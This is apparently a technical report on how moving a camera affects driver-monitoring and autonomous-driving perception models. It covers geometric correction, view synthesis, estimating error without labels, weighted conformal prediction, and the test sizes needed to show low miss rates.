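$$P_v=R^{\top}(P_c-t)$$

An activity classifier that receives only these joints should get roughly the same input from every camera. If the extrinsics are unknown, software can instead rotate the skeleton until the shoulders face a standard direction, though this discards which way the driver has turned.

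The weak point is depth, which the network has to estimate largely from apparent size when there is only one camera. If a driver at 80 cm is 10% larger than the network assumes, the network places the driver at 73 cm. This 7 cm error runs along the car if the camera is in front of the driver, and across it if the camera is at the side. The standard view therefore still depends on where the original camera was, and a hand near the gear lever could appear to be on it or beside it as a result. A skeleton also contains no phone or bottle, so the classifier has to infer those from the position of the hands.

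### Focal length and apparent distance

A detector that locates objects in three dimensions from one picture has to infer distance from their size in the image, which depends on the lens. A car 1.5 m tall at 30 m appears $1500\times1.5/30=75$ pixels tall through a lens with a focal length of 1,500 pixels. A model tuned to a focal length of 1,000 pixels computes its distance as $1000\times1.5/75=20$ m. In the cabin, the same change of lens would make a face at 70 cm seem to be at 47 cm, which could change the estimated gaze region even if the gaze angle were right.

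Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry-Guided Domain Generalization for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, correct this by converting every image to one standard camera. A pixel at horizontal position $x_i$ moves to

$$x_m=\frac{f_m}{f_i}\,(x_i-c_i)+c_m$$

where $f_i$ and $c_i$ are the focal length and image centre of the original camera, and $f_m$ and $c_m$ those of the standard one. The vertical formula has the same form. Because depth cancels out, this is just a resize and a shift. In the example, the picture shrinks to two-thirds of its size, the car becomes 50 pixels tall and the model places it correctly at 30 m.

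An ordinary detector trained on nuScenes, a large public driving data set, had an average precision of zero when tested on KITTI. The difference in the cameras' reported fields of view may explain this result. Five of the six nuScenes cameras have a focal length of about 1,260 pixels at full resolution, while the KITTI camera's is about 730. A detector tuned to those five cameras would place a KITTI car that is 20 m away at nearly 35 m, so its predicted box would not match the real one.

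In a separate comparison at KITTI's moderate difficulty, converting to a standard camera raised average precision from 5.3% to 16.9%. Cropping all images to the same field of view raised it to 19.5%, and also varying the camera's orientation during training raised it to 22.0%. A detector trained on KITTI's own labels reached only 19.0%, probably because nuScenes has many more images.

Orientation matters because a detector can also judge distance by how far below the horizon an object meets the road. With a camera 1.5 m above the road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 30 m away is 50 pixels below the horizon. Tilting the camera up by one degree lowers that point by another 17 pixels, and a detector that still expects the old horizon would place it at 22 m. To vary the orientation, Yang and colleagues convert positions in the picture to angles with an arctangent, then slide the image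 sideways for a turn or up and down for a tilt. This is exact only along the axes through the image centre, because they convert the horizontal and vertical positions separately, though they call it mathematically rigorous. They don't attempt to correct the camera's position, since that would require a depth for every pixel.

In their experiments, adding conventional feature alignment, which removes differences between cameras without regard to geometry, lowered average precision from 15.8% to 10.4%. Cameras facing forwards and backwards tend to record more distant objects than side cameras do, so removing information about the camera from the features also removes information about distance.

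### Camera parameters as inputs

Instead of correcting the image, a developer can give the network the camera's parameters and let it learn their effect. Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, show how badly this can go. Their system plans a car's path from the images of six cameras. For each pixel $(u,v)$, a pre-trained network estimates a depth $D$, and the software computes the pixel's position relative to the car,

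$$\mathbf p=R\left(K^{-1}[u,v,1]^{\top}D\right)+\mathbf d$$

where $R$ and $\mathbf d$ here give the camera's orientation and position on the car. The system encodes $\mathbf p$ as a list of numbers and adds it to the image features. All the training data came from one arrangement of cameras.

The test images came from a benchmark that Cho, Kang and colleagues built for *VR-Drive* (2025) by rendering nuScenes scenes from shifted cameras. The table gives the planning error, the average distance between the planned positions and those the car actually drove through.

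| Planner | Original cameras | 10° down | 0.7 m lower | 1 m forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World4Drive, the starting point | 0.48 m | 0.64 m | 5.01 m | 7.10 m |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | 0.49 m | 0.69 m | 0.90 m | 6.61 m |
| Cho and colleagues | 0.60 m | 0.70 m | 0.69 m | 0.72 m |
| AD-MLP, which uses no images | 0.29 m | 0.29 m | 0.29 m | 0.29 m |

To find the cause of the 6.61 m error, Hashimoto and colleagues kept the images from the moved cameras but computed the positions with the old extrinsics. This placed every point one metre too far back, yet the error fell to 0.51 m. Using the old extrinsics for only the four side cameras reduced the error from 6.61 m to 1.30 m, and using them for only the front and rear cameras reduced it to 5.62 m. The correct positions therefore increased the error far more than the changed images did.

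If a camera parameter never varied in training, any new value lies outside the training data. Suppose one step of a network computes $a+wc$, where $c$ is how far forward the camera sits, and $c$ was 1.7 m in every training example. Training can determine only the sum $a+1.7w$, so it can't distinguish $a=1.7,\ w=0$ from $a=0,\ w=1$, because both give 1.7. With the camera at 2.7 m, the first still gives 1.7 but the second gives 2.7, and nothing in the training data favors either. A deep network has many such steps, so its response to the new value is close to arbitrary.

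Klinghoffer and colleagues tested Cross View Transformers, a network design that takes the camera's position and orientation (its extrinsics) as an input. The network learned to ignore the extrinsics when it was trained in a simulator, where they were identical in every example. When it was trained on real recordings, where calibration errors made the extrinsics vary slightly, it learned to use them but still failed on new camera positions. When the researchers raised the camera by 0.8 m, the overlap between the predicted and true maps (IoU) was 0.003 with the correct extrinsics and 0.170 with those from before the move.

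This doesn't make wrong extrinsics a sensible remedy, and the low planning error in the first experiment is weak evidence that the planner used its cameras well. AD-MLP receives only the car's own motion, yet it had the lowest planning error in the comparison. Most of the test drives must be predictable from the car's current motion, so a planner can score well without detecting anything on the road. A large error still shows that something has failed, but a small one is about as uninformative as high overall accuracy in a driver-monitoring test where the driver is attentive 95% of the time. The rate of collisions with other road users, which is somewhat more informative, was 0.19% for AD-MLP and 0.06% for Cho and colleagues' planner on the original cameras.

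Another option is to leave the parameters out. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) does this in a network that draws road maps, and calls it robust to extrinsic perturbations. The test adds random errors to the stated extrinsics but leaves the images unchanged. The network's score stays at 35.3, while that of a network that uses extrinsics falls from 26.7 to as low as 7.5. The score could not have changed, because the network never receives the extrinsics. Ignoring them is a real advantage if a workshop enters the wrong calibration, but the test doesn't show what happens when the camera moves. The network still learned its mapping from pixels to road positions from the original cameras.

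Applying known geometry with a fixed formula, such as rotating a finished gaze estimate into vehicle coordinates, seems safer than training a model to use the geometry as an input. But a formula isn't always enough. Lift Splat Shoot, a second design that Klinghoffer and colleagues tested, uses one to place image features in space, and its accuracy also dropped sharply when the camera tilted. When the camera turned sideways, the model's maps were rotated by the same angle, and rotating them back reduced the error. That correction didn't work for changes in tilt or height.

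If the camera parameters have to be a learned input, they need to vary in training. Klinghoffer and colleagues tried a simple version of this, randomly rotating the stated extrinsics and the 3D labels together while leaving the images unchanged. IoU rose from 0.014 to 0.126 with the camera tilted down by 10 degrees, but only from 0.016 to 0.028 with it tilted up by 5 degrees. Doing better requires changing the images as well.

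### Training on rendered views

View synthesis means rendering how a recorded scene would have looked from another camera position. If the labels describe the scene in vehicle coordinates, they stay correct, so each labelled source image becomes a labelled target image. Klinghoffer and colleagues did this as follows:

1. A network estimates the depth of each pixel in a source image.
2. The software stretches the image over a 3D mesh shaped to those depths.
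3. It places a virtual camera at the target position and renders the mesh from there.
4. The new image keeps the original label, a map of the surrounding vehicles seen from above.
5. A new segmentation network trains on a mixture of original and rendered images.

The depth network was trained using the car's motion. The previous and next video frames were each rendered from the current frame's viewpoint and compared with the real current frame. For each pixel, only the smaller of the two errors counted, because an object hidden in one neighbouring frame is usually visible in the other. Laser measurements provided additional depths. The videos were recorded with a 120-degree lens and the final images cover only 50 degrees, so tilting the view left no blank borders to fill.

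They trained on real images and tested in a photorealistic simulator. The table gives IoU.

| Camera change | Source images only | Old extrinsics at test time | Varied extrinsics | Rendered views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.155 | – |
| 10° down | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.126 | 0.165 |
| 5° down | 0.037 | 0.141 | 0.128 | 0.161 |
| 5° up | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.028 | 0.173 |
| 1.5 m forward | 0.017 | 0.156 | 0.150 | 0.174 |
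| 0.2 m higher | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.145 | 0.177 |
| 0.8 m higher | 0.003 | 0.170 | 0.132 | 0.214 |

Training on rendered views brings every score close to 0.170 or above it. The average gain is 14.7 percentage points, which is nearly all of the lost IoU, although the abstract describes it as recovering 14.7% of the loss. (The 17% drop quoted earlier for a 10-degree tilt is presumably in percentage points too.) The 0.214 doesn't show that rendered data are better than real data, because the higher view is probably easier. In the researchers' other simulator, networks trained and tested on a higher camera also scored better.

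For several reasons, a developer should expect slightly worse results than those reported. The researchers trained three networks for each position, with 25%, 50% and 100% rendered images, and reported the best test score. A developer without target labels couldn't tell which network was best. Training on only rendered images worked less well than training on half, most likely because of flaws in the rendering. The researchers also didn't compare rendering with a plain warp. For the three tilts, which involve no parallax, a warp should have produced much the same images without any depth estimates. Only the height and forward changes need rendering.

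The simulator adds another uncertainty. With the camera in its original position, the source network scored 0.245 on real images and 0.170 on simulated ones. Klinghoffer and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the real test set having more vehicles per image, since the network scored 0.19 on real images with a similar number of vehicles. They reasonably argue that the comparison between methods is what matters, but no network in the study was tested on real images from a moved camera.

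### Rendering during training

The method above needs a separate network for each camera position. *VR-Drive*, by Cho and colleagues, trains a single planner on many positions. During training, a second part of the system reconstructs the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs (Gaussian splatting) and renders it from randomly chosen camera positions. The planner trains on both these views and the originals. According to the paper, the reconstruction is fast enough to run during training because it takes one pass through a network, whereas earlier methods had to fit each scene separately.

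In the comparison by Hashimoto and colleagues, this was the most stable camera-based planner. Its error was 0.60 m on the original cameras and at most 0.72 m under the five changes tested, but its collision rate roughly doubled in all but the mildest change, from 0.06% to between 0.11% and 0.14%. The stability of its error is more informative than the size, because the image-free planner's error was lower, at 0.29 m.

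The test images were also rendered, but by a different program. A planner trained on rendered images may have learned to tolerate rendering flaws as well as new viewpoints, while the planners it was compared with had not been trained on images with such flaws. Cho and colleagues say that their training reduces the effect of noise from synthesis, which is useful if the training images are flawed but makes the comparison harder to interpret. A fair control would also test every planner on images rendered from the original camera position, to measure the effect of rendering flaws without a change of viewpoint.

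Checking the rendered images is difficult because usually no real camera stood at the new position. *ArbiViewGen* (2025) colours laser points using the original six cameras and projects them into the new view as sparse reference points. This tests whether surfaces are in the right place, but only where the laser and an original camera both recorded them. *MV2* (2026) uses real pictures taken from several vehicles and finds that methods fitted to each scene separately consistently produce better new views than faster single-pass methods, for both small and large viewpoint changes.

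### Rendering a driver from a new position

View synthesis gets depth mainly from the camera's motion relative to the scene, which is missing inside a car. A road-facing camera moves past the scene, so consecutive frames show it from different positions. A cabin camera moves with the cabin, so the seats and wheel stay fixed in the image. The driver moves but also changes shape, so a developer would need a second camera, a depth sensor or a 3D model of the face to get reliable depths.

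Hidden surfaces are also a bigger problem at short range. If the camera moves sideways by $m$, an edge at depth $Z_f$ stops hiding a strip of the surface behind it, at depth $Z_b$, of width

$$m\,\frac{Z_b-Z_f}{Z_f}$$

If a steering-wheel rim is 40 cm from the camera, the driver's torso is 80 cm away and the camera moves 10 cm, the new view includes a 10 cm strip of torso that the rim hid from the original camera. The strip is wide enough to hide a phone, and the renderer has to leave it blank or invent its contents.

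Detail invented by the renderer can contradict the label. For example, a frame may show a driver with closed eyes from one side. If the new view includes the far eye and the renderer draws it open, the network trains on an open eye labelled "closed". Depth errors can do similar harm by making a phone visible through a steering wheel that should hide it. A few wrong pixels on an eyelid matter more to a drowsiness detector than rendering flaws on a distant building matter to a road map.

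A fully simulated cabin avoids the problem of hidden surfaces, because the software has a model of the whole scene. In *Transfer Learning for Driver Pose Estimation from Synthetic Data*, Sagmeister, Schörkhuber and colleagues built one with 16 human characters and three vehicles. They rendered 50,000 images from each of three positions, at the two A-pillars and the rear-view mirror, moving the camera by up to 1 cm and turning it by up to 5 degrees. They then trained a network to find the driver's joints in an image and tested it on real images from a camera above the passenger's door.

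| Real training images | Average precision without simulated images | Average precision after pre-training on simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 29.1% |
| 74 | 53.6% | 84.1% |
| 745 | 68.9% | 88.2% |
| 3,727 | 92.3% | 95.4% |
| 7,453 | 95.9% | 97.9% |

Training on simulated images alone gave worse results than training on 74 real ones, but combining the two gave much better results than either. Without real images, simulated people in random surroundings instead of a cabin gave only 0.8%, so the setting matters a great deal. For a manufacturer, this suggests that simulation is most useful when combined with a few dozen labelled images from the new camera.

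The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of viewpoint, because the images also changed from simulated to real and the real camera's position was similar to the simulated ones but not identical. The software also records 3D joint positions for all three cameras, which would allow a test of body pose in a standard view, but Sagmeister and colleagues measured only positions in the image. They leave phones and hazardous behaviour to future work, so their simulator can't yet produce many of the states that a driver monitor has to detect.

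All these methods require the new camera's position. For a car still in development, the design drawings give the position, and a supplier can render training images before the first prototype exists. The position of a retrofit camera on a suction cup is unknown until the installer chooses it. The developer can estimate it after installation and correct for it, or train for a range of positions in advance. Klinghoffer and colleagues tested the second option on a small scale, with half the training images from the original position and a sixth from each of three rendered ones. IoU averaged 0.206 on the rendered positions used in training and 0.178 on positions not used in training, so the network could do well without training on the exact position. The positions not used in training were two downward tilts and a higher camera, all still facing the road, a much smaller change than moving a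 cabin camera from the dashboard to the mirror.

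## Estimating the error on a new camera without labels

After a model has been adapted, someone has to decide whether it works well enough on the new camera. An engineer can count its mistakes on labelled images from that camera, but without labels, estimating the error requires an assumption about the new images, just as adaptation does. Unlabelled images can sometimes show that such an assumption is false, but they can't confirm it.

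### Two worlds with the same data

The argument has three steps:

1. An error estimate can depend only on what the engineer has: the model, the labelled source data and the unlabelled target images.
2. Two possible worlds can agree on all of these and still differ in the target labels.
3. The estimate is then the same in both worlds although the true error differs, so in at least one world it is off by at least half the difference.

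The impossibility theorems for adaptation use a similar pair of worlds. A phone hidden behind the steering wheel gives a realistic case for examining the second step. Suppose a model trained on images from a ceiling camera now receives images from a camera in the instrument cluster. In 5% of frames the driver is visibly distracted, and the model always detects it. In another 5% the driver has a hand low behind the wheel, and the model classifies the driver as attentive. The images are identical in both worlds, but in one none of those hands holds a phone and in the other all of them do.

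The model's error is 0% in the first world and 5% in the second, so any estimate is off by at least 2.5 percentage points in one of them. Its miss rate, the share of distracted frames it fails to detect, is 0% in the first and 50% in the second, so any estimate of that is off by at least 25 points in one of them. More unlabeled video doesn't help, because the pictures are the same in both worlds.

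Both scenarios may be far-fetched. If 40% of such hands held a phone in the source recordings, the same share probably do in the new car. The model would then miss 2% of all frames out of the 7% that show distraction, a miss rate of 29%. This estimate is sensible if drivers behave the same in both vehicles, but a fleet that requires phone cradles would break that assumption without changing the images.

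Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result for systems that return several possible labels. They also list assumptions under which the argument does not apply, including covariate shift, label shift and a limit on how far the joint distribution of images and labels can change. Moving a camera can violate the first two, as the mirror-camera example showed.

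### Confidence as an estimate of accuracy

The simplest estimator is the model's average confidence. If $q_i$ is the probability the model gives to its chosen label on target image $i$, the estimated accuracy over $M$ images is

$$\hat A=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i$$

This works if the model is *calibrated* on the target, meaning it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Engineers can calibrate a model on labelled source images, for example by temperature scaling, which divides all its raw scores by one constant. But *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that many calibration methods struggle to keep confidence matched to accuracy after a shift.

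Calibration can fail even under covariate shift. Suppose half the source images that a model classifies with 90% confidence show sunglasses, and the model is right on 80% of those and all of the rest. It is right on 90% of these images overall, so it is calibrated at that confidence level. If sunglasses appear in 90% of such images on the target, the model is right on only 82% of them but still 90% confident.

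Two other estimators use the source labels to correct for overconfidence:

- *Difference of confidences* subtracts the gap measured on the source. If average confidence was 95% and accuracy 90% there, and average confidence is 88% on the target, the estimate is 83%. This assumes that the model is equally overconfident on both cameras.
- *Average thresholded confidence* sets a threshold so that the share of source images above it equals the source accuracy. The share of target images above the same threshold is the estimate. This assumes that wrong answers above the threshold and right answers below it continue to balance.

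*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that average and thresholded confidence both require covariate shift. The earlier face crops show how the estimate can fail without it. Suppose a model that classifies crops into regions of the vehicle is correct and fully confident on every source crop. On the mirror camera, 95% of the crops look just like source crops from a different region and get the same confidence, so thresholded confidence estimates an accuracy of at least 95% when the true accuracy is at most 5%.

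On milder shifts, the estimates are often useful. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) compared them on 197 shifts, which included artificially corrupted small images and skin-lesion photographs from other institutions. The average error in estimated accuracy was 4.4 points for thresholded confidence, 7.3 for temperature scaling and 10.4 for difference of confidences. Their tool, which calibrates each predicted class separately, reduced these errors to 3.5, 7.1 and 9.8 points.

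Estimates of sensitivity, the share of each class that the model detects, were much worse, off by 20 points on average, or 15 with separate calibration. Estimates of the miss rate are off by the same amount, since the miss rate is 100% minus the sensitivity. None of the 197 shifts was a change of viewpoint, so the errors could well be larger when a camera is moved.

The miss rate is hard to estimate because a small error in the model's confidence can make the estimate far too low or too high. Suppose a model flags 600 of 10,000 frames as distracted with an average confidence of 70%, which implies 420 correct detections. It gives the other 9,400 frames an average 1% chance of distraction, which implies 94 misses. The estimated miss rate is then 94 out of 514, or 18%. If the true chance in those 9,400 frames is 3%, there are 282 misses and the miss rate is 40%, although accuracy is less than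 two percentage points lower.

### Agreement between models

A second approach runs two models on the same target images. Whenever they disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error is at least half the disagreement rate. This lower bound needs no assumptions, but it can't show that the models' error is low.

Estimating accuracy from how often two models agree requires an assumption about how often they make the same mistakes. If two models choose between two labels and make independent mistakes at the same rate $e$, they disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of images. A disagreement rate of 18% then implies an error of 10%. If the new camera makes both models wrong on the same 20% of images and changes nothing else, disagreement falls to 14.4% and the estimated error to 8%, while the true error rises to 28%.

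Two models trained on the same source camera are likely to share mistakes of this kind, because both have learned that a frontal face means "road", so models trained on different data are a better choice. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models and then sets a threshold on source data, as thresholded confidence does. That threshold must still be valid on the target camera.

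### Choosing among adapted models

Adaptation rarely produces just one model, because each method has settings, such as the strength of alignment, and training can stop at any point. Choosing among hundreds of candidates only requires ranking them, not estimating their accuracy. Researchers have proposed many scores for ranking models without labels.

| Score | What it rewards | How it can mislead |
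|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | Correct answers on source images | It may rank the unadapted model first |
| Weighted source error | Correct answers on source images that resemble target images | It needs overlap, and a few large weights can dominate |
| Entropy | Confident answers on target images | A model that always answers "attentive" can get a perfect score |
| InfoMax | Confident answers spread across the classes | It penalises a correct model when distraction is rare |
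| Cluster agreement | Predicted classes that match clusters of target features | Swapping two classes doesn't change the score |
| Consensus | Agreement with the average of all candidates | Most candidates may make the same mistake |

*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) also considers alignment distances such as MMD and CORAL as scores. Such a distance can be zero for a model that is wrong on every target image, as Zhao and colleagues' example showed.

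*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) tested scores for choosing models without target labels, using a million saved models from ten adaptation methods. Even with the best score for each method, choosing without target labels lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 6.3 points on average, depending on the method. On the earlier benchmark that goes from plain digits to digits over colour photographs, DANN models chosen with target labels averaged 92.2% accuracy, while those chosen by source accuracy averaged 57.6%, the same as with no adaptation.

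A larger range of scores hasn't solved the problem. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained over 80,000 models for eleven transfers between sets of medical images and tested 13 scores for choosing models without target labels. Choosing models with target labels gave an average accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 78.2% for the best score on each transfer. The largest gap was 10.6 points. A hospital without target labels would probably do worse, because the researchers used those labels to identify the best score.

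No score was consistently reliable. On one transfer between two types of retinal image, one score's rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.88 for models from one adaptation method and −0.42 for models from another, so in the second case it tended to rank worse models higher. In a test on brain scans, the adapted model selected using InfoMax had 76.2% accuracy, while the unadapted model selected the same way had 84.2%.

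Xiong and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, averaging the predictions of many chosen models, gave 78.0%, no better than choosing with the best single score. On one transfer, averaging gave 55.1% and the best score gave 74.9%. The second, choosing with a few target labels (25 brain scans, or 5% of the target validation images elsewhere), gave 79.5%.

### How published results benefit from target labels

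Musgrave and colleagues write that most papers on unsupervised adaptation choose models by their accuracy on target labels. This inflates results because it uses labels that a developer wouldn't have in practice. If the published score comes from the same images, it also favors models that scored well by luck. Suppose 150 models all have a true accuracy of 70%. On 500 test images, chance alone makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If their mistakes were independent, the best model would score about 75%. Models from the same training run share many mistakes, so the real effect is smaller.

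Luck may also account for part of the gap that Xiong and colleagues report, since their label-based choice apparently uses the same images as the final score. This is a particular concern for their brain-scan validation sets, which contain only about 100 scans. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the 10.6-point gap, which came from a larger collection of 5,856 chest X-rays.

The practice also makes papers difficult to compare. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects its own model without labels but compares it with the best accuracy other methods reach when their models are selected with labels, which favours the other methods. In driver monitoring, DBMNet's loss settings were compared on the test camera itself. A developer reading such papers should expect accuracy to be several points lower in practice, and should check whether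 the method would still beat no adaptation after that drop.

### Detecting that the camera has changed

Detecting a new camera position is much easier than measuring its effect on the error. A classifier can tell source frames from target frames by the cabin background alone, but its accuracy is a poor measure of the driver-monitoring model's error, because new seat covers may be just as easy to detect without increasing that error.

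Out-of-distribution scores have the same limitation. They measure how unusual an image is, for example by how far its features are from the nearest training features. A frontal face crop from the mirror camera gets a low score because the training set contains many frontal faces, yet the model labels it wrongly. A high score is more useful when it comes from the part of the image that the decision depends on, such as a face at an angle that the source camera never recorded.

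In a car, software can check the camera's pose directly:

1. The manufacturer stores the 3D positions of fixed points in the cabin, such as the corners of the rear window.
2. The software finds these points in the current image and estimates the rotation and position of the camera that would put them there.
3. It compares this pose with the one in the design drawings.

Even a one-degree turn should be easy to measure, and if the points lie at different depths, parallax distinguishes a turn from a sideways move.

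A camera's pose can be used to estimate its error only if someone has already measured the error at that pose on labelled data. A supplier could test a model at a range of angles and treat any camera outside that range as untested. This approach assumes that the same pose gives the same error in other vehicles, which was badly wrong when Wang and colleagues moved from saloon cars to a van.

Other sensors can provide a few approximate labels. Drivers usually look at a touchscreen when they press a button on it. If the model reports a glance at the screen during 85% of presses in the source car but only 20% in the new one, something is probably wrong. Steering behaviour can similarly help check drowsiness predictions. These comparisons are more informative than agreement between two camera models, which can make the same mistakes, because a touchscreen record doesn't depend on the camera image.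 However, they cover only some driver states, and a passenger may be the one pressing the button. Detecting screen glances correctly also doesn't show that the model can detect a phone in the driver's lap.

### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of labels instead of one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true label. The ordinary version works as follows:

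1. A score $s(x,y)$ measures how badly label $y$ fits image $x$, for example 1 minus the model's probability for $y$.
2. The software computes the score of the true label on $n$ labelled images that the model did not train on.
3. For an error budget $\alpha$, it finds the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of these scores.
4. For a new image, it returns every label whose score is no higher than this threshold.

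With 99 calibration images and a 10% error budget, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set contains every label to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%. However poor the model is, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time as long as the new image is *exchangeable* with the calibration images, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition fails when the new image comes from a different camera than the calibration images.

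Han and colleagues trace the weighted version to work by Tibshirani and co-authors in 2019. It restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the density ratios are known. Each calibration image counts in proportion to its density ratio $w_i$, and the new image has a weight $w(x)$ of its own. The threshold becomes the smallest $q$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\,s_i\le q} w_i\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_i w_i+w(x)\Big)$$

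The new image's weight counts only on the right-hand side, because its true label, and so its score, is unknown. Suppose the calibration weights sum to 50 and the new image has weight 10. Its share of the total is 10/60, or 17%, which exceeds the 10% budget. A finite threshold would have to cover calibration images with a total weight of 54 (90% of 60), but only 50 is available, so the set must contain every label.

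In the earlier face-crop example, target crops at 40 degrees left have weight 18, and source crops have an average weight of 0.95. With 100 calibration crops, the weights sum to about 95, so a new crop at 40 degrees left makes up 16% of the total once its own weight is added, and its prediction set includes every label. With 1,000 calibration crops, its share is about 2%, and the set can be smaller. More source data can't help with a crop at 80 degrees left, because that angle never occurs in the source and the crop's weight is infinite. With whole frames, every target image has infinite weight for the same reason.

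As with reweighting, the labels must be angles relative to the line of sight. If they are regions of the vehicle instead, the method can return a set that is small, which suggests high confidence, but excludes the right answer.

A valid guarantee is an average over all images, so it can hold even when the system fails on the cases that matter. If drivers are attentive 95% of the time, a system that always returns "attentive" meets a 90% target without detecting distraction. Han and colleagues measured this effect on activity recognition from body skeletons, using thresholds set on source data alone, without weights. On a new view, the sets contained the true label 92.4% of the time overall, but only 80.3% of the time for the worst of 60 activities. Using a separate threshold for each activity raised the worst figure to 87.5% but increased the average set size from 4.2 labels to 5.2.

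On another data set with a different sensor, coverage fell to 50.1% overall and to zero for the worst activity. The prediction sets contained 0.72 labels on average, so many were empty. An empty set can't contain the true label, so coverage could be at most 72%. An engineer could have calculated this limit without any target labels and so detected the failure, though not its full extent.

### When the answer is every label

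A prediction set that contains both "attentive" and "distracted" does not help a warning system judge whether the driver is distracted. Yet a system that always returns every label has perfect coverage, because its sets always include the correct one. A manufacturer that reports coverage should therefore also report the size of the sets.

The monitor is still right to give no single label, because the calibration images don't show how to interpret the new image and any one label would be a guess. If this happens on every frame, the developer learns before the car is sold that the calibration data are unsuitable, and can collect labels or correct the images geometrically. But a monitor that never gives a single label has failed as a product, and a car that relies on it to check the driver's attention would have to disable that function.

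Occasional refusals are harder to judge because they may coincide with danger. In the face-crop example, they occur exactly when the driver looks far to the left. If the system ignored those frames, it would miss every long look in that direction. It could instead count them as time when it can't confirm that the driver is watching the road, and warn if they continue for too long, though this would cause some false alarms.

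The more dangerous case is when the software should refuse but doesn't. Estimated density ratios can look plausible even without overlap, and if the new image's weight is too small, the software can return a single label. It would still display a 90% guarantee, even though the condition that guarantee depends on had failed.

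## What safety requires of a driver monitor on a new camera

A manufacturer can't determine a monitor's error on a new camera from unlabelled images, so it eventually has to test the monitor on labelled events from that camera. The test should measure missed dangerous states, false warnings per hour and delay in seconds. Most of the studies described so far report average accuracy instead, but two monitors with the same average accuracy can differ greatly on all three measures.

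### Average accuracy and what a driver experiences

Accuracy averaged over the classes can hide a complete failure on one of them. If a model's accuracy on phone calls falls from 90% to zero, that drop alone lowers its average over the 34 activities of Drive&Act by less than three percentage points.

The average also hides the number of false warnings. Suppose two monitors classify every 3-second window of video as attentive or distracted:

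| | Distracted windows detected | Attentive windows flagged | Average of the two classes | False warnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 99% | 19% | 90% | 228 |
| Monitor B | 81% | 1% | 90% | 12 |

An hour contains 1,200 windows, and the driver is attentive in nearly all of them, so even B's 1% false-alarm rate means about 12 false warnings an hour. If the driver is distracted twice in that hour and B catches both occasions, only 2 of its 14 warnings are correct. Deans and colleagues point out that false warnings can make drivers lose confidence in a system and switch it off. False alarms often come in bursts, for example while the sun is low, and software can merge a burst into one warning, so the real number would be below 12. But Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings, recommends at most one false distraction alert in 20 hours. If every flagged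 window caused a warning, that limit would allow one false alarm in 24,000 windows.

A warning also has to come in time. The European Commission's *Annexes* to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590 (2023), which set the EU's technical rules for distraction warnings, allow a driver travelling at 50 km/h or more to look down for at most 3.5 seconds before the warning. At 50 km/h, the car covers almost 50 m in that time. Accuracy per frame is a poor guide to how late a warning will be. At 30 frames a second, 3.5 seconds is 105 frames. If the model has an independent 99% chance of getting each frame right, it gets all 105 right only 35% of the time, so a timer that restarted after every wrong frame would usually be late. The rules therefore forbid a restart because of an image-processing artefact or a very brief glance away and back. Tolerating an occasional wrong frame removes most of the delay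 if errors are scattered, but not if the new camera makes the model misread a lowered gaze for a second at a time.

Averages over people and cameras cause a similar problem. If a monitor misses 2% of events at three camera positions and 30% at a fourth, its average miss rate is 9%, but each car has its camera in only one of these positions. A monitor that misses 2% of events for most drivers and 60% for the one driver in 20 whose eyes it can't read has an average miss rate of about 5%. Safety depends on how the monitor performs in the worst combination of camera, driver and lighting that the maker intends to support.

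### How many events and hours a test needs

If a monitor misses a share $p$ of events, the chance that it misses none of $n$ independent events is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below $p$, a test without any misses needs enough events to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a test needs 299 events if the monitor misses none, 473 if it misses one, and 628 if it misses two. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing the 299-event test without a miss, so the maker should plan a larger test.

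The calculation applies separately to each dangerous state at each camera position. Five states and four positions require 5,980 events, and testing day and night separately doubles that. Events recorded at the old position can't replace those at the new one unless the engineer assumes that the miss rate is the same at both, which is what the test is meant to check.

Frames from one event count as a single observation. Each glance at a phone shows one driver in one pose and one kind of light, and a model that misreads the first frame will probably misread most of the others. Four 3-second glances therefore supply 360 frames but only four observations, and detecting all four is compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%.

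Events from the same driver aren't fully independent either. If $m$ events come from each driver and the correlation between their outcomes is $\rho$, the effective number of events is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 10 drivers, 30 events each and a correlation of 0.1 between events from the same driver, the 300 events provide about as much information as 77 independent ones. A test without misses then shows a miss rate below about 4%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent events would show. Recruiting more drivers helps more than recording each one for longer.

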